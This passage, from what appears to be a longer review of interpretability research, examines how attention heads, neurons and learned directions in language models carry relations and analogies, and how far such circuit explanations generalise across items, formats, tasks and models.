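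The correct letter differs between the two prompts, so this test can't distinguish a head that carries the relation from one that carries the letter "A" or "B". The strongest head is close to the output, which makes the second possibility quite plausible. A head that suppresses whichever letter the model is about to give would also look like an object head. A better donor would have a different relation but the same correct letter, A. If image B in the original trial fitted the donor's relation, a head that carried the relation would push the model towards B, and a head that carried the letter would push it towards A.

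The researchers also set the strongest relational heads to zero and ran the same trials with and without written reasoning.

| Heads set to zero in Gemma-4-26B | Relational match chosen, direct answer | Relational match chosen, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| The strongest relational head | 86.7% | 100% |
| The three strongest relational heads | 50% | 100% |

Each figure is based on 60 answers. The return to 100 percent rules out some kinds of general damage, because the model could still see the images, compare them in words and name the right one. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that written reasoning doesn't need these heads to reach the answer. The heads are therefore necessary at most for direct answers.

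The direct answers fit the proposed competition less well. Removing the relational heads left the object heads in place, so we might expect the model to start choosing the object match and the relational rate to fall well below 50 percent. A model that gave the same letter every time would have a rate of exactly 50 percent. The ablation may have removed the link between the model's preference and the letter it gives, and the model could restore that link by first writing out which image matches.

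This experiment has no comparison with random heads. It also lacks the other half of a double dissociation, which would be to remove the object heads from a model that often chooses the object match and see whether it switches to the relational match. The researchers specify three object heads to remove but report no result for removing them.

The researchers compared relational heads with random ones on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They tested Gemma-4-26B on 66 puzzles and Gemma-4-31B on 80, and measured the share of cells each model filled in correctly. In both models, removing the three strongest relational heads lowered this score more than removing three random heads. They infer that the models use the same relational circuit for these puzzles.

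However, the random heads could come from any layer, and the study includes no unrelated task. Heads that matter for every question about an image would also matter for ARC-AGI-1. A simple check would be to ask the models to copy a grid unchanged, which uses the same input and output format but requires no rule.

### Heads sensitive to content or abstraction

In ordinary language, the items can affect the answer even when they shouldn't. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked people and models to complete short scenarios such as "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around. The painting is ___ Ali." The answer is "North of", whatever the object is. Yet both people and models did worse with paintings than with cities. In another scenario, someone turns on the stove while a drink or dish is on the table. When the item was coffee, 79 percent of people said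 it would get colder, but fewer than 1 percent said so when it was stew.

Studdiford and Lupyan made two kinds of change to each scenario to find out which heads were responsible. An abstraction contrast changes the relation, for example from "North of" to "South of". A content contrast changes an item, for example from the painting to a mountain. For each head, they estimated how much the answer would shift if that head's output came from the altered scenario. They called a head abstraction-sensitive if changing the relation had more effect, and content-sensitive if changing an item did.

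They then removed the heads of each type from Gemma-4-12B and measured how well the model's answers still correlated with people's accuracy. Removing content-sensitive heads weakened the correlation more than removing random heads, while removing abstraction-sensitive heads weakened it less. The pattern was the same across 15 models. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that these models contain both kinds of representation, but that the content-sensitive heads make their answers resemble people's.

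This finding concerns resemblance to people, including their mistakes, more than correct inference. The results for accuracy are less consistent. Across the 15 models, removing content-sensitive heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, but in Gemma-4-12B the estimate had the opposite sign.

The definition of abstraction-sensitive heads would include a head that carries only the answer, because the abstraction contrasts always change the correct answer and the content contrasts never do. Showing that these heads respond to the relation would require some contrasts that change the relation but not the answer.

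### When many relations share a component

If removing an attention head harms a model's performance on opposites, synonyms and translations equally, the head may be too general to explain how the model finds opposites, or it may be part of a general mechanism for applying relations. Which is right depends on what else the removal harms, so researchers need to say in advance which tasks it should harm and which it should not.

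| Claim about the component | Tasks that should suffer | Tasks that should not |
|---|---|---|
| It serves "opposite of" | Opposites, in any format | Synonyms and translations |
| It serves any relation shown by examples | Opposites, synonyms and translations | Copying, and recalling facts without examples |
| It produces a type of answer, such as a country | Any question whose answer is a country | The same kind of task with other answers |

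The last claim is easy to overlook. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, studied linear decoders, which are formulas that researchers fit to turn a model's activation for a subject into the answer for one relation:

f_R(v) = W_R v + b_R

The decoder for a relation R, such as "country of this capital", uses the activation v for the subject, such as Paris, and numbers W_R and b_R fitted for that relation. Christ and colleagues took the decoders for 47 relations and applied each one to the subjects of every other relation. If a decoder is specific, it should work only for its own relation. Most decoders worked best on their own relation, but several were also more than 70 percent accurate on another. For example, the decoders for the gender associated with an occupation and with a university degree each partly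 worked on the other's relation.

Christ and colleagues conclude that the decoders extract broad properties, such as gender or country, rather than distinct relations. Some of the overlap is more superficial. A decoder for a word's first letter also worked on superlatives, probably because "coldest" starts with the same letter as "cold". The researchers fitted these decoders from outside the model, so the overlap doesn't establish that the model's own components are shared across relations. But it suggests that a component for "author of" needs testing on other relations whose answers are people.

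In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 12 relations in Llama-2, such as the one between a company and its chief executive. For each relation, they found the 3,000 neurons whose activity best distinguished prompts about it from prompts about the others. They then set these neurons to zero and tested the model on new subjects. Accuracy fell for most relations, whereas setting 3,000 random neurons to zero made little difference.

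Liu and colleagues argue that only the relation can explain the drop, because the new prompts shared no subjects or answers with the old ones. But the two sets of prompts did share wording, such as "The CEO of … is", and the same types of subject and answer, so neurons that respond to the word "CEO" would also pass this test. Some of the neurons had effects in other languages too, which suggests that they don't depend on the exact English wording, but they might still depend on the prompts being about companies or people.

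Many neurons were not exclusive to one relation. The sets for "mother of" and "father of" shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, although the two relations also had many subjects in common. Removing the neurons for a star's constellation lowered accuracy in identifying a landmark's continent. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a shared notion of location. In the smaller model, removing one relation's neurons sometimes improved performance on another.

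Removing the neurons for which sport a person plays strongly affected questions about the position they play, but the reverse was not true. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model has to identify the sport before it can work out the position. If so, the sport neurons are general in the limited sense that they supply something both relations need. An average over all 12 relations would hide this asymmetry, so researchers should report the effect of each ablation on each relation separately.

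## How far must the explanation generalise?

A set of heads can pass every test so far and still matter only for the kind of prompt on which researchers found it, so they also have to test the explanation on new prompts. Measuring the model's accuracy on those prompts isn't enough, because the model may get them right in a different way. For example, removing Minegishi and colleagues' relational heads from Gemma-4-26B impaired its direct answers but not its answers with written reasoning. The model could answer both ways, but the explanation in terms of those heads applied only to its direct answers.

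A model may fail on a new film because it doesn't know who directed it, even though the heads that carry "director of" work normally. Researchers therefore need to measure accuracy and repeat their interventions on the new prompts.

Suppose researchers have found heads for "opposite of" using English lists such as "old : new". The table lists some ways new prompts could differ from these, ordered roughly from small changes to large ones.

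| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Items | Other opposites, such as "hot : cold" |
| Relation | Synonyms instead of opposites |
| Format or language | A multiple-choice question, or a list in French |
| Task | Judging whether a statement about opposites is true |
| Way of answering | The model writes out its reasoning first |
| Model | A larger model, or one from another family |

### New items and relations

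Changing only the words in a task can change which connections a circuit search returns. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task. The model sees five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and should produce the target. The task is simpler than an analogy, but its rule is the same whatever the words are, so different words shouldn't require a different mechanism.

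The words came from four bands, according to how often each word occurs in the models' training text, and a mixed condition was added for comparison. Running the circuit search ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits. The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. In Pythia-1.4B, the overlap averaged 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Most of the variation came from repeating the search on a new sample of words, so the low overlap between bands doesn't show that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

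To see whether the remaining difference mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in all five conditions, added those found for only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by about 76 percentage points on that band and 73 points on the others, so the connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones.

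They attribute this to redundant pathways in the model. ACDC keeps one pathway and discards the others, as it did with Chen and colleagues' OR gate, and small differences between prompts can determine which one it keeps. In all but the smallest model, connections found in at least three of the five conditions accounted for at least 99 percent of the difference in accuracy between the shared core and the full circuit. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

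To test whether the method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components in six of the models. In those models, the overlap was 0.79 between repeated searches for the same rule and 0.21 between searches for different rules. Adding one rule's connections did not help with the other rule.

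However, circuits did not transfer perfectly between frequency bands. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words got 92 percent right on more common words, but circuits found with more common words got only 72 percent right on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for more common words. A researcher who used only common words would therefore have found a circuit that was incomplete for rare ones, even if the mechanism was the same for both.

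The choice of scoring method could have hidden all this. Edge-level scoring keeps only the connections the search selected. Source-level scoring keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. If the search selected the connection from head A to head B, source-level scoring also keeps A's connections to every later component, and any of these might carry the answer. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections common to all five conditions scored about 12 percent with edge-level scoring and 97 percent with source-level scoring.

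Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level scoring as the main measure, with at least three searches per condition. Source-level scoring can still reasonably support claims about which heads are involved, but not about how they are connected.

A new relation may involve different heads. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the two identity rules shared many symbolic induction heads, but heads that scored high for opposites tended to score low for synonyms. Given the copying study, we should be careful about inferring two mechanisms from different heads scoring high. A better test would be whether the heads found with synonyms can restore the right answers on opposites.

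### New formats and languages

Opiełka and colleagues tested whether heads that produce the right answer also represent the relation the same way across formats. Their prompts covered seven relations, which were opposites, synonyms, categories, causes, translation, past tenses and plurals. Each relation appeared in English lists, in lists in another language and in English multiple-choice questions. They studied two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

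For function vectors, every attention head was ranked by Todd and colleagues' patching score, averaged over relations and formats. For concept vectors, the heads were ranked by representational similarity analysis, which gives higher scores to heads whose outputs are similar for prompts with the same relation, whatever the format.

Each vector is the sum of the outputs of the top-ranked heads. The two rankings have few top heads in common. In Llama-3.1 70B, only six heads were in the top 100 of both rankings. Two random sets of 100 from that model's 5,120 heads would share about two, so the rankings are not completely unrelated.

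The function vectors depended strongly on format. In Llama-3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. But function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular if one came from a list and the other from a multiple-choice question. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, though they kept some information about format.

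The function vectors still grouped by format when Opiełka and colleagues had the model answer multiple-choice questions with a word instead of a letter, so the type of answer does not seem to fully explain the grouping. Nor does the use of different heads for each format. Three heads in Llama-3.1 70B ranked in the top ten for all three formats, but their outputs for the same relation were also nearly perpendicular between lists and multiple-choice questions. The same heads can apparently help with a relation in two formats while sending a different signal in each.

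The next experiment tested how the vectors affect the model's answers. Each prompt gave three examples of one relation, then two examples of translation into French, and then a new word. The model normally continued with a French translation, and the researchers added a vector to steer it back to the first relation. In one prompt, where the new word was "salty", Llama-3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49 percent and "sweet" 2 percent before steering. The table gives the largest change in probability, in percentage points, after the researchers added a vector for "opposite of".

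| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English list | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French list | start of a French word for "sweet", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice question | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from French lists steered the model towards an opposite in French, and the one from multiple-choice questions steered it towards the bracket that precedes an answer letter. This example uses a single prompt, and the researchers had used opposites to choose the steering strength, so it probably overstates how well both methods work. The other relations showed the same trade-off less clearly. Function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects when they didn't.

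Concept vectors don't seem to be tied to English answers either. When the prompt was in Spanish, a concept vector from English opposites steered the model towards the Spanish opposite, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). But concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They seem to strengthen a relation that is already in the prompt, whereas function vectors can introduce one.

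A head helps cause the answer if changing its output changes the answer. It represents the relation abstractly if its output stays much the same when only the format changes. These results show that function-vector heads help cause the answer but largely do not represent the relation abstractly. Researchers who had studied only English lists could have thought a signal meant "opposite of" when it meant "give an English opposite as the next item in a list".

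The ranking for function vectors might favour format-specific heads because it uses patches between prompts of the same format. Opiełka and colleagues checked this by patching between formats in Llama-3.1 70B. The top five heads again included some of the usual function-vector heads and none of the top concept heads. Patching from French lists into English ones raised the probability of the right answer by up to 41 points, but patching from lists into multiple-choice questions raised it by at most 2. There is therefore little evidence that the signal from a list can drive a multiple-choice answer.

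The study offers two hypotheses for how the two sets of heads are related. Concept heads may detect the relation and pass it to function-vector heads, which apply it. Or the two sets may work independently, with the concept heads as part of a backup circuit. The researchers point out that both sets are in similar layers, which fits the second hypothesis, since heads in the same layer can't read each other's output. But on other tasks, Pinier and colleagues found that removing concept heads lowers accuracy more than removing random heads, which is easier to explain if concept heads contribute to normal processing.

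One way to decide would be to remove the concept heads and record the outputs of the function-vector heads. If the first hypothesis is right, those outputs should lose information about the relation. If the concept heads are only a backup, the outputs should change little, and removing both sets should do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

### New tasks

An explanation can partly carry over to a new task if the model reuses some components and replaces others. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) investigated this with a benchmark called Generalized Associative Recall. A typical prompt is "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of", and the answer is "animal". The model has to find what Mary has and then apply the relation "kind of". Other versions add a negation ("Mary doesn't have a kind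 of") or ask whether a complete statement is true.

In Vicuna-33B, which has 60 layers with 52 attention heads each, the circuits traced for eight of the benchmark's 384 tasks shared some parts.

| Heads | Proposed job | Reuse |
|---|---|---|
| True and False heads | Respond to whether a statement fits the facts in the prompt | Shared by yes/no questions and completions |
| Higher-order induction heads | Carry information from the worked example to the current question | Shared by ordinary and negated completions |
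| Higher-order local heads | Carry information from the person's name to the final position | Different for ordinary and negated completions |
| Predicting heads | Attend to the right item and produce the answer | Different for different relations |

The shared heads determine what kind of answer the prompt requires, while the heads that produce the answer vary with the relation. Yang and colleagues' results on letter strings suggested a similar division, in which attention heads choose the relation and other components apply it. But Ni and colleagues chose tasks that Vicuna performs well, decided by hand which path to trace at each step, and left minor branches out of the circuits they presented. A fuller search might find more differences between tasks.

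The researchers also forced several types of attention head to attend to the expected words. This brought Vicuna-33B's accuracy close to that of the larger Llama-3-70B, and above it on negated completions, which suggests that attention to the wrong words causes many of the errors. It is weaker evidence that the model can solve the tasks with these heads, because the researchers had to know where the relevant information was before they could direct attention to it.

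The True and False heads also carry information about whether statements from outside the benchmark are true. The researchers recorded the activity of two True heads and two False heads, and trained a small classifier to judge from this activity whether statements were true. The classifier was 87 percent accurate on one public dataset and 86 percent on another, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Nobody removed the heads while Vicuna judged these statements, so we don't know whether the model uses them there.

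Simple counts of shared heads are common but harder to interpret. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a comparison in GPT-2 Medium where the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John shared about 78 percent of its heads with a circuit for naming the colour of an object. The comparison used one search per task and did not check whether the heads were connected in the same way. The same head can also send different signals in different prompts, as with the three heads in Llama.

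### Written reasoning and other models

According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, a 2024 study by Dutta and colleagues found that when Llama-2 7B writes out its reasoning, it uses the same induction-like heads for several kinds of step, including making decisions, copying and inferring a rule. Heads chosen only for inferring rules were enough for over 90 percent accuracy on all of these steps, so the explanation generalised well across them.

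Dutta and colleagues also found that several pathways produced the answer at the same time. Some drew on the question, some on the worked examples and some on the reasoning the model had just written. This could explain why Minegishi and colleagues' relational heads became unnecessary, because a model that has already written "image A has the same pattern" can read the answer from its own text. An explanation of written reasoning therefore has to include the text. Researchers could change an intermediate conclusion in the text, let the model continue, and see whether the final answer changes to match.

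Head numbers don't correspond between different models, so only a head's function can carry over. Ni and colleagues searched separately for True and False heads in three sizes of Vicuna. For each question, they activated the heads that matched the correct answer and switched off the others. Accuracy rose by 17 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model, 14 percent in the 13-billion one and 6 percent in the largest, which had less room to improve. All three models come from the same family, so this is much weaker evidence of generality than Yang and colleagues' tests across three families.

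### Predicting unseen behaviour

Researchers can usually reconcile an explanation with results they have already seen, but predicting which new prompts a model will get wrong is much harder. Lin and colleagues' shortcut explanation, for example, correctly implies that their small GPT-2 should fail when an equation subtracts a variable.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers can also use such predictions to decide between rival explanations. In its machine translation example, one explanation is that the model responds to gender directly, and the other is that it uses a person's profession as a proxy. Both can be reproduced on the original data, but they predict different behaviour on unusual inputs, and researchers can determine which intervention would work only from that difference.

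Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether a known mechanism can predict errors. In the sentence about Mary and John, the model has to work out whether the answer is the first or the second name. Researchers had already located this information in the activations. To predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would be right on a new sentence, they did the following:

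1. Run the model on the new sentence and record the activation that should hold the position of the answer.
2. Patch it into several familiar sentences that the model gets right.
3. Check whether the model now picks the name in that position.
4. The more often it does, the more likely the original answer is to be correct.

They call this counterfactual simulation, and they compare it with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives results for six of their ten changes to familiar prompts. Where they tested several versions of the confidence measure, it gives the best score.

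| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John: names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Is a price within a range: other currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Recalling facts: other language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Recalling facts: other examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions: added distraction | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
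| Following an instruction: longer prompt | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes. Its advantage was largest on tasks with a well-understood mechanism. Confidence scored 0.94 on familiar sentences about Mary and John. When the names changed, it became much less reliable, while counterfactual simulation remained almost as reliable as before.

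Some activations in early layers had a strong causal effect on the answer when patched but were poor predictors of whether it was correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early values easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. The method also requires running the model on each new prompt, so it can flag a likely error but doesn't identify beforehand which kinds of prompt will cause one.

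Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, predicted how models would behave on new inputs without using those inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. A model could judge every training string correctly by checking either that the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal or that the brackets were properly nested. The two rules disagree on strings like "())(", which the models never saw in training.

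The researchers examined how each model's heads responded to familiar strings. In some models, at least one head reliably distinguished positions where the string so far had closed more brackets than it had opened. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. But checking for such a head would miss many of the models that followed the rule, since only 68 percent of them had one.

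On models held out from the analysis, the presence of such a head scored 0.85 on the same kind of ranking measure. The model's size and training settings scored higher, at 0.95. But for combinations of depth and training settings that were not in the data used to fit the predictor, the settings were almost useless (0.54), while the heads still scored 0.73.

The heads that predict the rule don't always help to carry it out. Li and colleagues made all the heads spread their attention evenly, which removes the pattern. Models with one type of head then followed the nesting rule less often on the new strings, but models with another type followed it more often, so the second type had been interfering with the rule it predicts. A correct prediction therefore doesn't show that a head is part of the mechanism, because the head may only be a reliable sign of what the model has learned.

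The same experiment shows why researchers should repeat ablations on new inputs. Evening out the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, but had large effects on new ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24), so a head that looks unnecessary on familiar prompts may be essential on others.

### Wrong or merely narrow?

An explanation that fails on new prompts may still be correct for the old ones. If Gemma's relational heads are necessary only for direct answers, an explanation of direct answers can include them, but they can't explain how the model solves the same problem when it writes out its reasoning.

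The claim that the function-vector heads carry the relation "opposite of" is too broad even for English lists, because the signal they send there also depends on the format. Tests on other formats revealed this, but it was already true of the original prompts. The description of what the heads carry therefore has to change, since limiting the old one to English lists would still leave it too broad.

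Sometimes the part of a model that researchers have explained works normally, and the failure is elsewhere. On the harder tasks in the Generalized Associative Recall benchmark, the higher-order induction heads still attended to the expected words, but several other types of head did so less. The lower accuracy on those tasks isn't evidence against the explanation of the induction heads, but it shows that they can't produce the answer by themselves.

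An explanation has to generalise as far as the claim researchers make for it. A number-combining circuit in Lin and colleagues' model could correctly explain the model's answers to problems with no subtracted variables, but it would be wrong as an account of composing relations, even for those problems.

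## Does the model follow the proposed algorithm, and could another fit as well?

Researchers can identify the right components of a circuit and still be wrong about what those components compute. Suppose a set of heads is necessary and sufficient for ABA and ABB answers, and patching them from an ABB prompt turns an ABA answer into an ABB one. The heads might carry the role of the missing item, as in Yang and colleagues' three-stage procedure, or they might carry a distance, such as "go back two places" for ABA and "go back one" for ABB. On prompts that end like "ks ixe", both procedures give the same answers, and removing or restoring the heads has the same effect under both.

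### Swapping the variables of an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm accurately describes a more complicated system. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Researchers first write the algorithm as a set of variables, each calculated from earlier ones. An algorithm for ABA and ABB could have a role variable R and a filler variable F:

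R = A if the third item of each example repeats the first, B if it repeats the second

F = the item with role R in the unfinished example

answer = F

They then map each variable to some of the model's activations. For instance, R could correspond to the outputs of the symbolic induction heads at the last position, and F to those of the retrieval heads. They test the mapping with an interchange intervention, in which they run the model on a base prompt but replace the activations for one variable with their values from a source prompt. They make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether the two answers match.

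Suppose the base prompt is "iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe" and the source prompt is "wo fe fe, du ti ti, mi lo", which follows ABB with other tokens.

| Variable taken from the source | R | F | Answer the algorithm predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | ks | ks |
| R | B | ixe | ixe |
| F | A | lo | lo |

This is ordinary activation patching, but the algorithm specifies in advance what the model should output after each swap. If the activations mapped to R carried the source's answer, swapping them would produce "lo" instead of "ixe".

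Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the model and the algorithm give the same answer:

accuracy = matching answers / swaps

If the model's answer matches the algorithm's prediction in 170 of 200 swaps, the accuracy is 85 percent. How well this supports the algorithm depends on the choice of prompts. Suppose the source follows the same rule as the base in 100 of the 200 swaps of R. The algorithm predicts no change in those cases, so a model that is always right without intervention would match on all 100 even if the swapped activations had no effect. That leaves only 70 matches among the other 100 swaps, which should change the answer. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for the swaps that should change the answer. They should also report the model's accuracy without swaps, because the model may miss a predicted answer for reasons unrelated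 to the mapping.

A three-line algorithm leaves out most of what happens in a model with billions of parameters. Geiger and colleagues prove that any mapping of this kind is equivalent to ignoring some components, then grouping the others into variables, then treating many different activations as the same value. In the example, the researcher ignores most heads, groups the symbolic induction heads into R, and divides their possible outputs into two values, A and B.

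Geiger and colleagues illustrate the theory with a task about relations between relations. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (Y₁), whether the second pair matches (Y₂), and whether Y₁ equals Y₂. They built a small network by hand to follow this algorithm, with four neurons for Y₁ and four for Y₂. Suppose neither pair matches, so the output is "true". Replacing the values of the four Y₂ neurons with their values from an input whose second pair matches should change the output to "false", because Y₁ and Y₂ now differ.

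### When a variable is a direction

In a trained model, a variable may not have neurons or heads of its own. Suppose two neurons store the role as the sum of their activations and the filler as the difference. The base activation is (3, 1), with sum 4 and difference 2, and the source activation is (1, 5), with sum 6 and difference −4. Replacing either neuron's base value with its source value would change both the role and the filler. To swap only the role, we set the activation to (4, 2), which has the source's sum of 6 and the base's difference of 2.

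Researchers don't know beforehand which combinations to use, so they learn them with distributed alignment search. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the usual version, which works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and a number k of coordinates to stand for the variable.
2. Multiply the base and source activations by a matrix W that rotates them into new coordinates.
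3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the model continue.
4. Adjust W to make the algorithm's predicted answer more probable, over many pairs of prompts.
5. Measure interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

In symbols, the patched activation is

h′ = W⁻¹[first k coordinates of W·h_source, remaining coordinates of W·h_base]

Makelov and colleagues worried that a search that rewards only the right output, as step 4 does, could find a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

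### A grid of entities and relations

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, tested a similar kind of proposal in two pretrained models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They wrote short texts about several people or objects, such as "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm", followed later by "Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin". To answer questions about such a text, a model has to keep track of which city belongs to which person under which relation. Dai and colleagues propose that it numbers the people and the relations in the order in which the text introduces them:

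| | Relation 1: comes from | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

To find the two indices in the models, they recorded the activation at each city name in layer 15. They then used partial least squares, a form of regression, to find the directions that best predict the indices. Two to five directions were enough to predict both almost perfectly. When they plotted the activations along the top two directions, the cities formed a grid, with entities separated along one direction and relations along the other.

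The next experiment moved activations around this grid. The question was an analogy: "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The answer is "Berlin", because Perm is where Sean lives. Dai and colleagues chose this format because a direct question, such as where Jose is now living, would let the model find the matching words in the text and copy what comes next. They changed the activation h at "Berlin" in the text using the formula

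h* = h + αWᵀ(p − Wh)

where W now contains the directions from the regression, Wh is the activation's place on the grid, p is the place to move it to, and α sets the size of the move. They tried 10,000 target points for each name. The logit of "Berlin" was highest when its activation was in the cell for entity 2 and relation 2, and fell smoothly as the activation moved away.

This makes it likely that the model finds "Berlin" by its place on the grid. Dai and colleagues propose an algorithm in which the model takes the relation index from "Perm" and the entity index from "Jose", combines them at the last token, and retrieves the item in that cell. If the model follows this algorithm, each change to an index should produce a specific new answer. For example, the answer to "Sean to Phoenix, Jose to?" is "Austin", but shifting the relation index at "Phoenix" from 1 to 2 should make it "Berlin".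 In all five types of text, shifts like this lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the predicted one. Shifting the entity index, or either index at the last token, provided further support.

These shifts add an average difference between neighbouring indices, so they are not strictly interchange interventions. The measured effect is a change in logits, whereas interchange intervention accuracy would also measure how often the predicted answer ranked first.

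Dai and colleagues found that disturbing the activations along the grid's directions greatly reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect. But random directions are a weak control, because in Eftekharizadeh's experiments, directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced most of an effect that random directions did not reproduce. Dai and colleagues already used random labels to check the regression, and directions fitted to those labels could serve as a stricter causal control.

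The grid's position varies with the type of text, and directions fitted to one type often predicted the indices poorly in another. The predictions improved after the researchers shifted the activations by the average difference between the two types. However, they calculated this shift separately for each cell, so they had to know an activation's indices before they could shift it. Since the shift moves each cell's average activation to its position in the text used to fit the directions, it was largely guaranteed to improve the predictions.

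It is also unclear what the relation index measures. It persisted when later sentences mentioned the relations in a different order, so it reflects more than word position. But items also tended to be closer together in this space when their relations had similar meanings, such as "hates being" and "dislikes being". The variable may therefore combine order of introduction with meaning, in which case an algorithm that uses only a number leaves out the meaning.

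Dai and colleagues did not trace which heads or MLP layers write the indices and which read them. Their results are better evidence for the proposed variables than for an account of how the model calculates them. Yang and colleagues assume that each item carries an index, which is the part of their explanation they did not test in Llama, so the two studies partly complement each other.

### Analogy as vector addition

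When a model is small enough, researchers can watch an algorithm develop during training. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, a separate study from the one on matching images, trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head. The data described two categories of ten entities each. Every ordered pair of entities in the first category had a relation, chosen at random from 10,000, and the second category had the same relations between its own entities. The model learned three kinds of facts:

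- **Atomic:** entity 1 has relation r to entity 2.
- **Compositional:** following relation r and then relation s from entity 1 leads to entity 3.
- **Analogical:** the counterpart of entity 1 in the other category is entity 1′.

A token f marked the analogical facts, so the model was given "1 f" and had to produce "1′". The researchers held out a tenth of the compositional facts and a tenth of the analogical ones. The model first memorised the training facts, then answered the held-out compositional questions, and only later found the held-out counterparts. A category of ten entities has only ten counterparts, so each run tested analogy on a single item. But the model also learned to find held-out counterparts when there were 100 entities in total.

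Analogy was much more fragile than composition. It never appeared with 100 relations, presumably because the entities' relations were then too similar for the model to tell which entities were counterparts. With 1,000 relations, the model learned to find counterparts but later lost the ability. A small amount of weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters from growing large, made analogy appear sooner, but a large amount prevented analogy while still allowing composition.

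Minegishi and colleagues propose that the model finds counterparts in two steps. First, training arranges the entities of the two categories in matching patterns in the embedding space, the space of vectors that represent the tokens at the input. Second, attention copies the vector for the source entity to the position of f, where the model adds the two:

target ≈ source + f

For example, if entity 1 is at (1, 2) and f is (5, 0), the model searches for an entity near (6, 2). If the same shift maps every entity to its counterpart, the model can find a counterpart that was not in its training data.

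To measure the first step, they used Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between counterparts:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here h is an entity's vector, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are counterparts and 0 otherwise. The energy fell before the model learned to find new counterparts, and rose again in the run where the model lost that ability. For the second step, the measurements were f's attention to the source and the similarity in direction between f and the shift from source to target. The attention tended to increase before the model's analogies improved, and the similarity increased as they improved.

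However, the proposed algorithm needs a consistent shift from each source to its counterpart, and energy measures how close the two are. If every counterpart is exactly f away from its source, the addition works perfectly however long f is, but the energy increases with the length of f. Minegishi and colleagues also note that the overall size of the vectors can affect the energy. The comparison of directions is therefore better evidence for addition, though nobody altered f or the embeddings to see whether the answers changed as predicted.

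The arrangement may also be only one way to solve the task. It was largely absent in a four-layer model trained with the default settings. Deeper models did poorly on the analogies with those settings but could do well with a different learning rate. If the successful deep models also lack the arrangement, they must find counterparts another way.

### Do Gemma models do the same?

Minegishi and colleagues then looked for the same mechanism in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first category of their prompt, relation a links entity 1 to 2 and relation b links 1 to 3. In the second, a links 6 to 4 and b links 6 to 7. They tell the model that 1 corresponds to 6 and ask what 3 corresponds to. The answer is 7, because b links 1 to 3 and 6 to 7.

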